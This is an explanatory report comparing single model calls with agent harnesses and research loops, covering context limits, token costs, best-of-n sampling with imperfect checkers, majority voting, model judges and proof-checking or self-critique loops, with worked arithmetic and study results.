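# Research-style loops against single prompts: when a harness helps a language model on hard tasks

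## What a harness adds to a single model call

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns text. On its own it cannot open a file, run a test or look anything up, and it keeps nothing between requests. A harness is software that makes up for these limits by calling the model, giving it tools, and controlling what text goes into each call and when to stop. Many researchers call it a scaffold. Claude Code, which Anthropic builds around its Claude models, and Codex, OpenAI's counterpart, are both harnesses. So are many smaller research programs that use a model to work on proofs, puzzles or security flaws.

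Definitions of a harness differ on borderline cases. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) requires a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. By that definition, a script that sends one question ten times and keeps the most common answer is not a harness, because it has no tools. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed results for 18 models under different scaffolds, do count repeated sampling and voting among the things a scaffold manages. The broader definition better suits the question of what a harness adds to a single call, since repeated sampling is about the simplest addition possible.

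### One call

In an invented example, the owner of a 300,000-line payments program wants to know why it occasionally charges a customer twice. The simplest approach is a single call, with one request to the model and one answer back. This report also calls that "one-shot prompting", although much of the research literature uses "one-shot" for a prompt that contains one worked example of the task.

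Models work on tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. A model's context is all the text it has in one call, and the context window is the most it can hold, including both the question and the answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the reference page for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of 1 million tokens and a limit of 128,000 tokens on what one request can return. At roughly ten tokens a line, the payments program runs to 3 million tokens. Sending all of it would produce an error, so the owner has to guess which files matter and paste those in. Filling the window may also be unwise, because accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Engineers call this effect context rot.

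The input is therefore the complaint, an instruction and perhaps forty files. The model's first output is reasoning that the owner never sees, since developers now train their strongest models to reason at length before they answer. Its tokens take up room in the window like any others. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts the amount at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which OpenAI bills as output. If the reasoning uses up the whole allowance, the call ends and the owner pays without getting a visible answer.

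When the owner of a payment program pastes its code into a single prompt and asks for the cause of a bug, the model usually names a suspect, such as a function that resends a payment after a timeout, and proposes a patch that nobody has run. If the faulty function is in a file the owner left out, the model is guessing about code it hasn't seen. A second request starts from zero unless the owner pastes in the first exchange.

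### The same task in a default agent harness

A default agent harness is a general-purpose harness that people use as supplied. Claude Code and Codex are default harnesses that are also native, meaning the model's developer built them. A default harness can be very small. The agent in *mini-swe-agent*, from a Princeton and Stanford team, is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is a command shell.

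Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what Codex sends to the model and receives back. The first prompt contains general instructions, a description of every available tool, a note on which folders the model's commands may write to, and the current directory, followed by the owner's complaint about double charges. The model typically replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell and a command that searches the code for the word "charge". The model cannot run this command itself, so Codex runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. With the search results in its context, the model may next call a tool to open one of the files. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

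Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a small repair of this kind in four turns. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and confirms that all the tests pass, then reports back. The double charge is harder to fix because no test fails yet, so a person or a call to the model has to write one that does.

The model is stateless between steps (Grootendorst, 2026, *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*). What looks like memory at step 30 is the record of steps 1 to 29, which the harness sends again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the process as a control loop. Let s_t be the state at step t, meaning the full context plus any stored memory, and let c be the rule the harness uses to build a prompt from that state. The model, as a probability distribution π_θ over outputs,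 produces an action a_t ~ π_θ(· | c(s_t)). The harness carries out the action, gets a result o_t, and computes the next state from s_t, a_t and o_t. The model receives only c(s_t), not s_t. A single call is this loop with one step and no o_t, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats it as a degenerate case of an agent.

The record grows at every step and eventually nears the limit of the context window. Codex then compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter list of items that represents it. Claude Code does much the same, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

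Resending the record with every call also makes the cost of a run hard to guess. Suppose the first prompt has 20,000 tokens and each of 50 calls adds 4,000 more, 1,000 of them written by the model. The run then uses 5.9 million input tokens. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, it would cost about $49. But each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charges only $0.20 per million tokens for the repeated part. That lowers the cost to roughly $5, leaving aside any charge for storing the copy. A budget, the limit on what a method may spend, can therefore be quite different depending on whether it is set in tokens or dollars. The experimenter also has to set one. Anthropic's toolkit for running Claude Code's loop inside other programs, for example, leaves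 the caps on turns and spending off by default.

### The same task in a research loop

A research loop is a harness that repeats a round of work (propose, test or look up, record, revise) until it runs out of budget or meets a stopping rule. To investigate the double charge, the harness could first give the model the complaint and a list of the program's functions, and get back eight suspect functions. For each suspect, the harness makes a fresh call that contains only that function, the code that uses it and the complaint. The model returns a hypothesis and a test that should fail if the hypothesis is right. The harness runs the test and records the suspect, hypothesis and result on one line of a notes file.

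The next round starts from the notes. In round two, the model receives a dozen-word note that a test of the timeout theory did not reproduce the fault under light load, whereas the default harness would still include every file it had opened. The model then proposes testing under heavier load or looking for a different cause. The loop ends when a test charges a card twice on the old code and once on the patched code, or when the money runs out.

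The line between a research loop and a default harness is blurry. Claude Code can start subagents, separate conversations that begin with a fresh context and pass back only a summary. It also keeps notes that outlast a session. Anthropic's glossary has an entry for a "verification loop", in which the user supplies a check and the model works until the check passes. A strong model in a default harness might well follow the whole procedure above without being told to. In a research loop, the author fixes the procedure in advance, so the model cannot skip the test or stop because a patch looks plausible.

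### What the extra calls can contribute

Gundlach and colleagues list eight kinds of things a scaffold manages, from terminal access to self-critique. To judge whether a loop helps, it is more useful to ask why additional calls should improve the answer. There seem to be four reasons.

A harness can make more attempts. The same prompt gives different answers on different calls, so the owner could send the forty files five times and get five theories. Best-of-n means making n independent attempts and choosing one. It needs a way to judge the attempts, because choosing at random is no better on average than making a single attempt.

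A loop can also give the model feedback from a checker, which is anything that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a scoring function, or another model call. This goes further than best-of-n, where the checker only picks among finished answers. In a loop, the checker's output goes into the next prompt, so the model can respond to the particular way its last attempt failed. Reflexion, a 2023 agent described in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023), is an early example. It gave GPT-4 a record of its previous action and the outcome, asked how it could have done better, and put the reflection into the prompt for the next try. This method depends on the checker, because a test that exercises the wrong code path will steer every later round away from the fault.

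A harness can also use context focusing, which means giving a call only the function, file or subproblem at issue. This avoids context rot and makes each call cheap, but it can also leave out information needed to find the answer. If the double charge arises from the interaction between two functions that are each correct alone, a call that contains only one of them cannot reveal the bug.

The last is memory that persists between calls, here the notes file. It stops the loop from testing the same theory twice and lets an investigation run far beyond the length of any context window. But wrong notes persist too, and writing "timeout theory ruled out" after one badly designed test could make the whole run fail.

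Real loops combine feedback with repeated attempts, since every revision after a failed test is also another attempt. When a loop with feedback does better than a single call, the improvement may come from the feedback or just from the extra attempts.

### Three meanings of "the loop wins"

The remedy is to be exact about the comparison. Suppose the owner has 100 known faults in programs like this one. A single call always finds 20 of them, finds another 50 one time in five, and never finds the remaining 30. On average it finds 20 + 10 = 30, a pass rate (the share of tasks solved) of 30%. Suppose also that a call costs $0.50, and that the research loop, the default harness and a set of five independent calls each spend $2.50 per fault. These are invented results:

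| Method | Cost per fault | Faults found, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | $0.50 | 30 |
| Default agent harness | $2.50 | 41 |
| Research loop | $2.50 | 48 |
| Five independent calls, a test picks the best | $2.50 | 54 |

The loop scores 18 percentage points higher than a single call, and a paper that reported only this would look impressive. But it scores 6 points lower than five independent calls with the same total budget. Those five calls find the 20 easy faults and about 34 of the 50 middling ones, because each call has a one-in-five chance of finding a middling fault, and the chance that all five miss it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Giving every method the same budget separates the effect of the loop's structure from the effect of spending more. The loop scores 7 points higher than the default harness, which is the comparison that matters to somebody who already has Claude Code installed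 and is deciding whether to build anything else.

The five attempts reach 54 only if a test can recognise the right patch. Without one, they yield 30 again for five times the money, so a fair study gives the loop and its rivals the same checker. Otherwise it partly measures the value of having a test suite. The totals also don't show which faults each method found. If 10 of the loop's 48 were among the 30 faults that a single call never finds, a bigger budget could reverse the result, because independent calls level off at 70. Rerun noise, the change in results when the same set-up runs again, could also reverse it, which is a serious worry for a gap of 6 faults in 100.

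Published work often leaves the choice of baseline implicit. Gundlach and colleagues state that they measured scaffolds against one general-purpose harness, and note that many would have looked far better against a baseline without tool calls. Zhang and colleagues argue that any benchmark score for an agent measures the model and harness together, and that a score without a description of the harness cannot support a comparison between models on long tasks. Even a comparison at equal cost is open to dispute, because a user can also spend more on a single call by raising the setting for how long the model reasons.

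As early as December 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated the value of such additions in terms of training compute, the computation used to train a model. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the addition, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5. They put the gain above 10 on a programming benchmark for LATS, an agent that searches through a tree of possible actions, because LATS using the older GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt that included worked examples. LATS also used about 80 times the computation per answer, and the estimate doesn't show how 80 independent attempts would have done. They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Their survey also predates models trained to reason at length.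 It counts asking a model to think step by step as an enhancement, equivalent to more than a ninefold increase in training compute on many benchmarks, at up to ten times the computation per answer. Current models do this within a single call, so it is now part of the baseline.

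## Repeated attempts and how the answer is chosen

A more elaborate loop is only worth using if it beats simple repeated attempts that use the same amount of compute, and some loops don't. On AIME, an American high-school maths competition, a majority vote over repeated attempts has beaten automatically designed harnesses.

In best-of-n, the harness sends the same prompt n times in separate calls. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution. A checker then passes or fails each finished answer, and the harness returns one that passed. If the checker scores the answers instead, the harness returns the highest-scoring one.

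The harness can also make the calls one at a time and stop at the first answer the checker accepts. This gives the same chance of a right answer as making all n calls and picking at random among the accepted answers, but takes fewer calls on average. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, simulated both policies on programming-contest problems, using the measured solve rates of older open models. Stopping early did about as well as making all n calls and saved 5 to 25% of the budget.

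Majority voting doesn't need a checker. The harness extracts the final answer from each attempt, groups the identical ones and returns the most common. This works when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. It doesn't work for the double-charge bug in the payments program, because two correct patches would rarely match line for line.

### The arithmetic of attempts and checkers

Let p be the chance that a single attempt is right. If n attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one is right, which researchers call coverage, is 1−(1−p)^n. For a hard task with p = 5%, coverage is about 64% with 20 attempts (1−0.95²⁰) and about 90% with 45.

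Coverage only becomes a pass rate if the harness can tell which attempt is the right one. Suppose the checker accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Take 1,000 attempts at p = 5%, with t = 90%. Fifty attempts are right, and the checker accepts 45 of them. The other 950 are wrong. If f = 5%, the checker accepts 47.5 of those on average, so more than half of what it lets through is wrong. In general an accepted answer is right with probability

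pt / (pt + (1−p)f).

The denominator, call it s, is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. It accepts at least one of n attempts with probability 1−(1−s)^n. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the harness delivers a right answer, a product that Iyengar proves is exact when the attempts on a task are independent. For p = 5%:

| Checker | Right answer after 20 attempts | Wrong answer after 20 attempts | Right answer, unlimited attempts |
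|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (t = 100%, f = 0) | 64% | 0% | 100% |
| t = 90%, f = 1% | 56% | 12% | 83% |
| t = 90%, f = 5% | 42% | 44% | 49% |

Even the worst of these checkers is worth having, since a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time. But the last column doesn't depend on n, because the share of accepted answers that are right stays the same however many the harness collects. More attempts only make it more likely that the checker accepts something, so they stop helping once that is nearly certain. With f = 5%, unlimited attempts succeed 49% of the time, which is worse than twenty attempts with f = 1%. In that case, money is better spent on improving the test suite than on a twenty-first attempt.

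The ceiling is also lower on harder tasks. A checker with f = 1% gives a ceiling of 83% at p = 5% but only 48% at p = 1%, where there are 99 wrong answers for every right one. So hard tasks, where people most want to make many attempts, need the strictest checkers.

Rejecting right answers does much less damage, provided there are attempts to spare. A checker with t = 90% and f = 0 reaches 60% after twenty attempts, against 64% for a perfect one, and still approaches 100% with more attempts. With a single attempt, rejecting right answers does more damage than accepting wrong ones. Iyengar studied a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, with another model judging each patch. Throwing out patches that the judge rated below 0.5 cut the pass rate at one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of those patches were good and the agent couldn't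 try again. The best policy used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

### Why real systems fall short of the formula

The formula assumes that every task has the same p. Suppose instead that p = 10% for half the tasks and the model can never solve the other half. The average is still 5%, but coverage after twenty attempts falls from 64% to 44%, and it can never pass 50%. With the f = 5% checker, the final answer is right 31.5% of the time instead of 42%. In the half the model can't solve, the checker accepts a wrong answer on 64% of the tasks.

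Real benchmarks look more like this mixture than like the uniform case. In the best-known early measurement, *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model of that time, on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of the same kind of bug reports. One sample solved 15.9% of the issues, and with 250 samples, at least one sample solved 56%. If every issue had been equally hard, ten samples would have been enough for 82%. Instead, coverage climbed slowly, often rising by roughly the same amount each time the number of samples grew by a fixed factor.

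Brown and colleagues compare the 56% with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. The comparison favors resampling because the 56% counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 patches was right, and a developer without the benchmark's tests would still have to find that patch. In formal proofs, a program verifies every step, so higher coverage directly means more problems solved.

Iyengar quantified the gap on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, it would be expected to solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. Its actual solve rates on each problem imply 61%. It almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

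Switching models gives a limited gain because different models often fail on the same problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B correlate at 0.80 across MATH. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent. Whole agents also share failures. Of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, 26 were solved by none of the 175 systems whose results Iyengar collected, and 67 were each solved by fewer than 5% of them.

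Uneven difficulty also makes late acceptances less trustworthy than early ones. In the half-and-half example with f = 5%, an answer that the checker accepts on the first attempt is right 49% of the time. If the checker has already rejected twenty attempts, the task is probably from the impossible half, and an answer it accepts on the twenty-first is right only about 20% of the time.

### Tests that pass wrong code

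Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this effect on programming tasks. HumanEval is a set of short Python exercises with a few unit tests each, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same exercises. The study used the original tests as the checker and the extended ones as the truth, with at least 200 samples per task from models of various strengths. It estimated how each model would do with unlimited samples by measuring how often code that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones.

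Several weaker models stayed below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even in the limit of unlimited attempts. More tries cannot close the gap if a weak model's accepted answers are right less often than a strong model's single attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks whose original tests were poor. Grading with the same tests that chose the answers would have hidden this result, so any best-of-n score deserves extra scrutiny when the checker is also the grader.

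They also penalized wrong answers that pass, such as a bug that reaches customers. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong accepted one lost between 0 and 8, and an abstention earned nothing. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even though computation wasn't counted, and it could be zero for a weak model and a large penalty. This is because answers accepted on later attempts are worth less, and at some point the next answer that passes is more likely to hurt than to help.

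Iyengar's later replication is compatible with this, although it found that stronger models' wrong answers pass the original HumanEval tests more often (1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o). Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong answers that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing answers that are wrong. A strong model's wrong answers are near misses, so they are more likely to pass, but it produces few of them. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of tasks and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept all correct code. Then about 88% of the weak model's accepted answers are right, and about 97% of the strong model's.

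A checker's error rates therefore have to be measured again for each new model. Iyengar proposes a pilot that runs the system a few dozen times on tasks with known answers to estimate the solve rates and the checker's error rates. These estimates go into the formula, which gives the number of attempts, the models to use and the strictness of the check. Across seven benchmarks, the resulting plans came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark. The data came mostly from 2024 models, so the method is a better guide than the settings it picked.

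### Majority voting

Voting relies on agreement between attempts instead of a checker, and with enough votes it almost always returns the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time. If no wrong answer appears in more than 10% of attempts, enough votes will almost always return the right one. If one wrong answer appears in 40% of attempts, enough votes will almost always return that answer, and accuracy on the question falls from 30% to nearly zero. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof. Across a whole benchmark, voting accuracy converges to the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one (*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, 2026).

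That share can be far below coverage. In Iyengar's MATH data, voting over samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stalls near 43%, while coverage reaches 98%.

Shared errors reduce the information that extra votes add. By a standard formula, N votes with an average pairwise correlation of ρ carry about as much information as N/(1+(N−1)ρ) independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a contest in which AI systems solve olympiad-style problems on limited hardware, calculates that eight attempts at ρ = 0.3 count as 2.6. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the formula to a much larger vote and finds that a thousand voters at ρ = 0.1 count as about ten.

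The contest entrants tried to make the voters less alike by giving each one a different strategy, such as starting from small cases or working backwards. They concluded that this doesn't work and that the strength of the underlying model matters far more. Polling different models also fell short in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Giving weak and strong models equal votes may explain part of the shortfall. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of that is luck, since there were 15 models and only a few options to choose from.

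Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested voting on models that reason at length before answering. Qwen3, an open model family, can run with reasoning switched on or off using the same weights, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning. Two sizes of Qwen3 and four other models answered each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times.

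Wrong answers were more alike with reasoning on in all ten comparisons across model size and benchmark. On MATH-500, two randomly drawn wrong answers from the larger Qwen3 matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the figures were 74% and 61%.

Voting removed at least as large a share of errors for reasoning models as for other models. On MATH-500, eight votes added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, but the reasoning models started between 94.8% and 96.4% and had little left to gain. Voting removed a quarter of the errors there in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed about 16% of the errors for reasoning models and 9% for the rest. Reasoning makes errors harder to outvote, but it also leaves fewer questions that the model usually gets wrong (14% of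 problems instead of 37% for Qwen3).

So voting still helps modestly, but it takes eight times the compute. Althoubi tried seven methods of weighting votes by the model's confidence across the models and benchmarks, 280 combinations in all, and none reliably beat a plain count. These were open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the strongest commercial ones, and Althoubi tested no model on problems that were mostly too hard for it.

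### When the only checker is another model

A research plan or an essay has no test suite and no single right answer, so a harness can't choose among candidates by running tests or counting votes. Usually a model judges them instead. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) described frontier models of early 2025 as much worse at verifying answers than at producing them, unless the harness gave them careful instructions for checking.

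A judge's f in the formula can be very high. Iyengar used public verdicts from eight language-model judges on maths answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine calls raised both, to 95.5% and 53.4%, so the extra calls did not help. The judges often made the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On GPQA, however, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the pass rate by 1.2 points with four attempts and 4.8 points with 64.

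Whether to collect more verdicts depends on whether the judge usually gets a given item right. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows this for a single judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which marked coding agents' work against checklists. On the 80.2% of checklist items it usually got right, repeated votes pushed accuracy towards 100%. On the other 19.8%, which it usually got wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven. The study sorted the items using the same runs it then voted over, so the sorting itself produces some of this pattern. Panels of different judges gain little. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best of ten three-judge juries beat the best single judge by 0.06 points.

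Those studies had right answers to grade the judges against. Judging which of two research ideas is better is a harder test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) does this with AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Groups of four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, argued over their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and the two scores were at least two points apart. The model reads both proposals and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

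The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Almost all the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest at general agent work. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

Suppose a best-of-n harness generates four proposals and has such a judge pick one by knockout, in two rounds of pairwise choices. If the judge is right 60% of the time in each round, it picks the best proposal 36% of the time, against 25% for a random draw. A judge that is right 77% of the time would pick it 59% of the time. The real figures would probably be lower for both judges, because *TASTE* left out the close calls.

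The human figure of 77% needs some care because it was measured after discussion and after filtering for confidence and large gaps, while the models got no discussion. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is about chance. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so it is hard to say which model is ahead. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. They think these two results suggest that future models could close the gap.

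Models do much better at a related skill, choosing experiments, when they can see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended machine-learning research problems. The model chose experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model saw the results before choosing again. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with less than half of their computing budget (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). *TasteVal* and *TASTE* cover different kinds of research, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a model in *TasteVal* could recover from a poor choice after seeing the result, whereas a model in *TASTE* had to judge pairs of proposals from their text alone.

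## Loops that check and revise an answer

Revising a failed attempt should be a better use of money than starting over each time, as best-of-n does, provided the criticism is right. A proof checker's criticism is reliable, but a model's criticism of its own proof often isn't, which explains much of the spread in the published results.

### The procedure

Most of these loops are variations on the same steps:

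1. The model receives the problem and writes a complete draft.
2. A critic examines the draft. It either accepts it or returns a report of what is wrong.
3. The model receives the problem, the draft and the report, and writes a revised draft.
4. The critic examines the new draft, preferably in a fresh call that has not seen the earlier exchange.
5. The loop stops when the critic accepts a draft, sometimes several times in a row, or when the budget runs out.
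6. If the same draft keeps failing, the harness drops it and starts again from step 1.

Restarting matters because a draft built on a wrong idea can still be wrong after any number of local repairs. A harness that never restarts uses its whole budget on the model's first idea.

The critic can be a program. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, comes with software that checks every step and reports which line failed and why. A program can also check an answer to a logic puzzle against the puzzle's rules. In other loops the critic is another call to the same model, with instructions to look for mistakes.

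A little arithmetic shows why this choice matters. Suppose a share p of first drafts is right. Over a whole run, the loop repairs a share r of the wrong drafts and spoils a share d of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1−p)r − pd,

which is positive only when p is below r/(r+d). Lean accepts a complete and correct proof, so the loop stops there and d is zero. Such a loop can waste money but it can't lower the score. A model that criticises its own work sometimes talks itself out of a right answer. The more often its first draft is right, the more it has to lose.

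### When a program supplies the criticism

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles such as sudoku and nurikabe, each with exactly one solution. In the single call, the model received the board as text and had to return all its moves at once. In the loop, it could make a move, ask for a check, and read which rule the board broke (for example, that two shaded cells were touching). It continued until it solved the puzzle or gave up. The median attempt took 29 turns and 17 minutes.

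| Model | Puzzles | Single call | Loop with rule feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking | 84 | 28.6% | 33.3% | +4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking | 30 | 0% | 30.0% | +30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting | 84 | 20.2% | 56.0% | +35.7 |

Waugh describes gains ranging from 4.8 points for models that already reason well to 30 points for models that don't reason before answering. The two Claude rows fit this pattern, but GPT-5.2 doesn't. At its highest setting it is a strong reasoner, yet it gained the most of the three. With reasoning switched off, it solved none of its 30 puzzles even in the loop. So the loop isn't simply a substitute for reasoning, because the model still has to be able to work out what to do about a broken rule.

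These figures are rough because each comes from one run, and the 4.8 points amount to four puzzles out of 84. Server failures also distort them. At the highest setting, 35% of GPT-5.2's single-call requests on the full set of 300 puzzles failed before returning anything, apparently because a time limit cut them off after two or three hours. Waugh counts those as unsolved. A loop splits the work into many shorter requests, so part of its advantage may come from staying under that limit, although loop runs hit errors as well.

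There was also no comparison at equal cost. A loop attempt with GPT-5.2 at this setting cost $9.74 on average. A program can check a finished board, so best-of-n would have been an easy control. If each call had a 20.2% chance of solving any given puzzle, four single calls would solve 59% of the puzzles, slightly more than the loop did. Uneven difficulty would lower that figure by an unknown amount.

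*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair test in formal proofs. It used two cheap models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems written in Lean. The harness first makes five independent attempts at each theorem and runs the loop only if all five fail. When Lean rejects a proof at some line, the harness keeps the steps above it, and an automatic routine tries standard closing steps from there. If those fail, the harness shows the model the earlier failures and Lean's messages, and asks it to finish the proof from the goal that Lean printed at that line.

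With Haiku, the number of theorems proved rose from 175 after five attempts to 212 after the loop. With Luna, it rose from 149 to 202. Ten of Haiku's 37 extra proofs and 17 of Luna's 53 needed no new model call, because the automatic routine could finish one of the first five attempts. A best-of-5 harness that only checks whether Lean accepts each proof would discard these nearly finished attempts.

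With Haiku, the five attempts cost $0.67 for the whole benchmark, and the loop cost another $0.77. At the average price of an attempt, $0.77 would have bought about 20 more independent attempts at each of the 69 remaining theorems, or fewer if hard theorems take longer proofs. The main comparison doesn't include that control. The closest baseline writes proof sketches and fills the gaps automatically, without showing the model Lean's feedback. It added two theorems with Haiku and four with Luna, and cost about twice as much as the loop.

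Acharya and colleagues also removed parts of the harness one at a time:

- Stopping after the first round of the loop lost 8 theorems with Haiku and 13 with Luna.
- Hiding the failed attempts and Lean's messages from the model lost 4 and 5.
- Removing the lemma search, the strategy hints, the automatic routine or the tree of partial proofs changed the total by two at most, in either direction. Three runs of the full system with Haiku gave 212, 214 and 213, so changes this small could be rerun noise.
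- Removing the model call that predicts which theorems are hopeless gained 1 theorem with Haiku and 5 with Luna, but raised the cost of the loop by 41% and 26%.

Extra rounds and the checker's verbatim feedback increase the number of proofs found, while the prediction step saves money. The other parts overlap so much that removing any one of them makes little difference.

### When the model criticises itself

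In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models of the time to review their own answers to reasoning questions with no outside information, and accuracy usually fell. Earlier studies that reported success had often used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. This protected every right draft and so set d to zero, but real users don't have the correct answer to check against. In 2024, Tyen and colleagues reported that models were bad at finding the mistake in a chain of reasoning but could often correct it once told where it was.

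Newer models do better, though the gain from plain reflection is still modest. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, gave 170 competition problems to four models from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI. All the correction loops started from the same first answers, 42.2% of which were right, and ran for up to three rounds.

| Loop | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy, points | Break-even first-draft accuracy |
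|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reflection | 10.2% | 4.2% | +4.1 | 71% |
| Self-Refine | 17.3% | 4.5% | +8.1 | 79% |
| Agent-Guided Process Verification | 38.7% | 1.7% | +21.6 | 96% |

The last column applies r/(r+d) to the two rates. The result is only a guide, because both rates would change on easier problems. In Self-Reflection, the model reconsiders and corrects its answer in one step. Self-Refine uses separate calls for the feedback and the revision. Both methods rely entirely on the model's own assessment of its answer.

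Zou and colleagues' method, Agent-Guided Process Verification, tries to find the first mistake in a solution, a step that Tyen and colleagues had found hard. One model call breaks the solution into a sequence of claims, including claims that the answer covers every case. A second call checks them in order, running Python or an equation solver where a claim needs computation, and stops at the first one that fails. A third summarises the evidence, and a fourth redoes the solution from the failed claim onward. Much of the criticism still comes from the model, which selects what to check and how.

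In one of their failed cases, the problem asked for every remainder that a certain expression can leave on division by 32. The checking step tested the first 50 whole numbers, found the same eleven remainders that the revised answer listed, and passed it. The 51st number gives a remainder not on the list, and the complete answer has sixteen. The computation was right, but the model had chosen too small a range. Overall, 52% of the final outputs were first answers that passed the first check, and a quarter of those were wrong.

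Process verification also uses many more tokens. With one of the DeepSeek models, it used about 89,000 per problem, against 36,000 for Self-Refine and 6,500 for the first answer. Zou and colleagues therefore compared the loops at equal numbers of extra tokens. At 40,000 per problem, Self-Refine was ahead, 59.4% to 54.7%. Process verification overtook it at around 61,000 and led 65.9% to 61.8% at 90,000. A careful checker needs enough tokens to finish a round before it can improve the answer.

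They did not compare the loops with fresh attempts using the same number of tokens, and 89,000 tokens are enough for about 13 fresh answers. Their closest baseline, a majority vote over three attempts with a different prompt, scored 39.6% on average, slightly below a single answer. All four models ran with hidden reasoning switched off, so the results provide little evidence about models that already check their answers at length within one call.

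Yichen Huang and Lin Yang did use models that reason at length in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (2025). They built a loop for that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six proof problems for school students. The model drafts a proof and then improves it in a second call, partly because one call's reasoning allowance is too short for such a problem. A verifier then lists errors and gaps, and the model revises the proof. The harness accepts a proof only after it passes five checks in a row, and abandons a draft that keeps failing.

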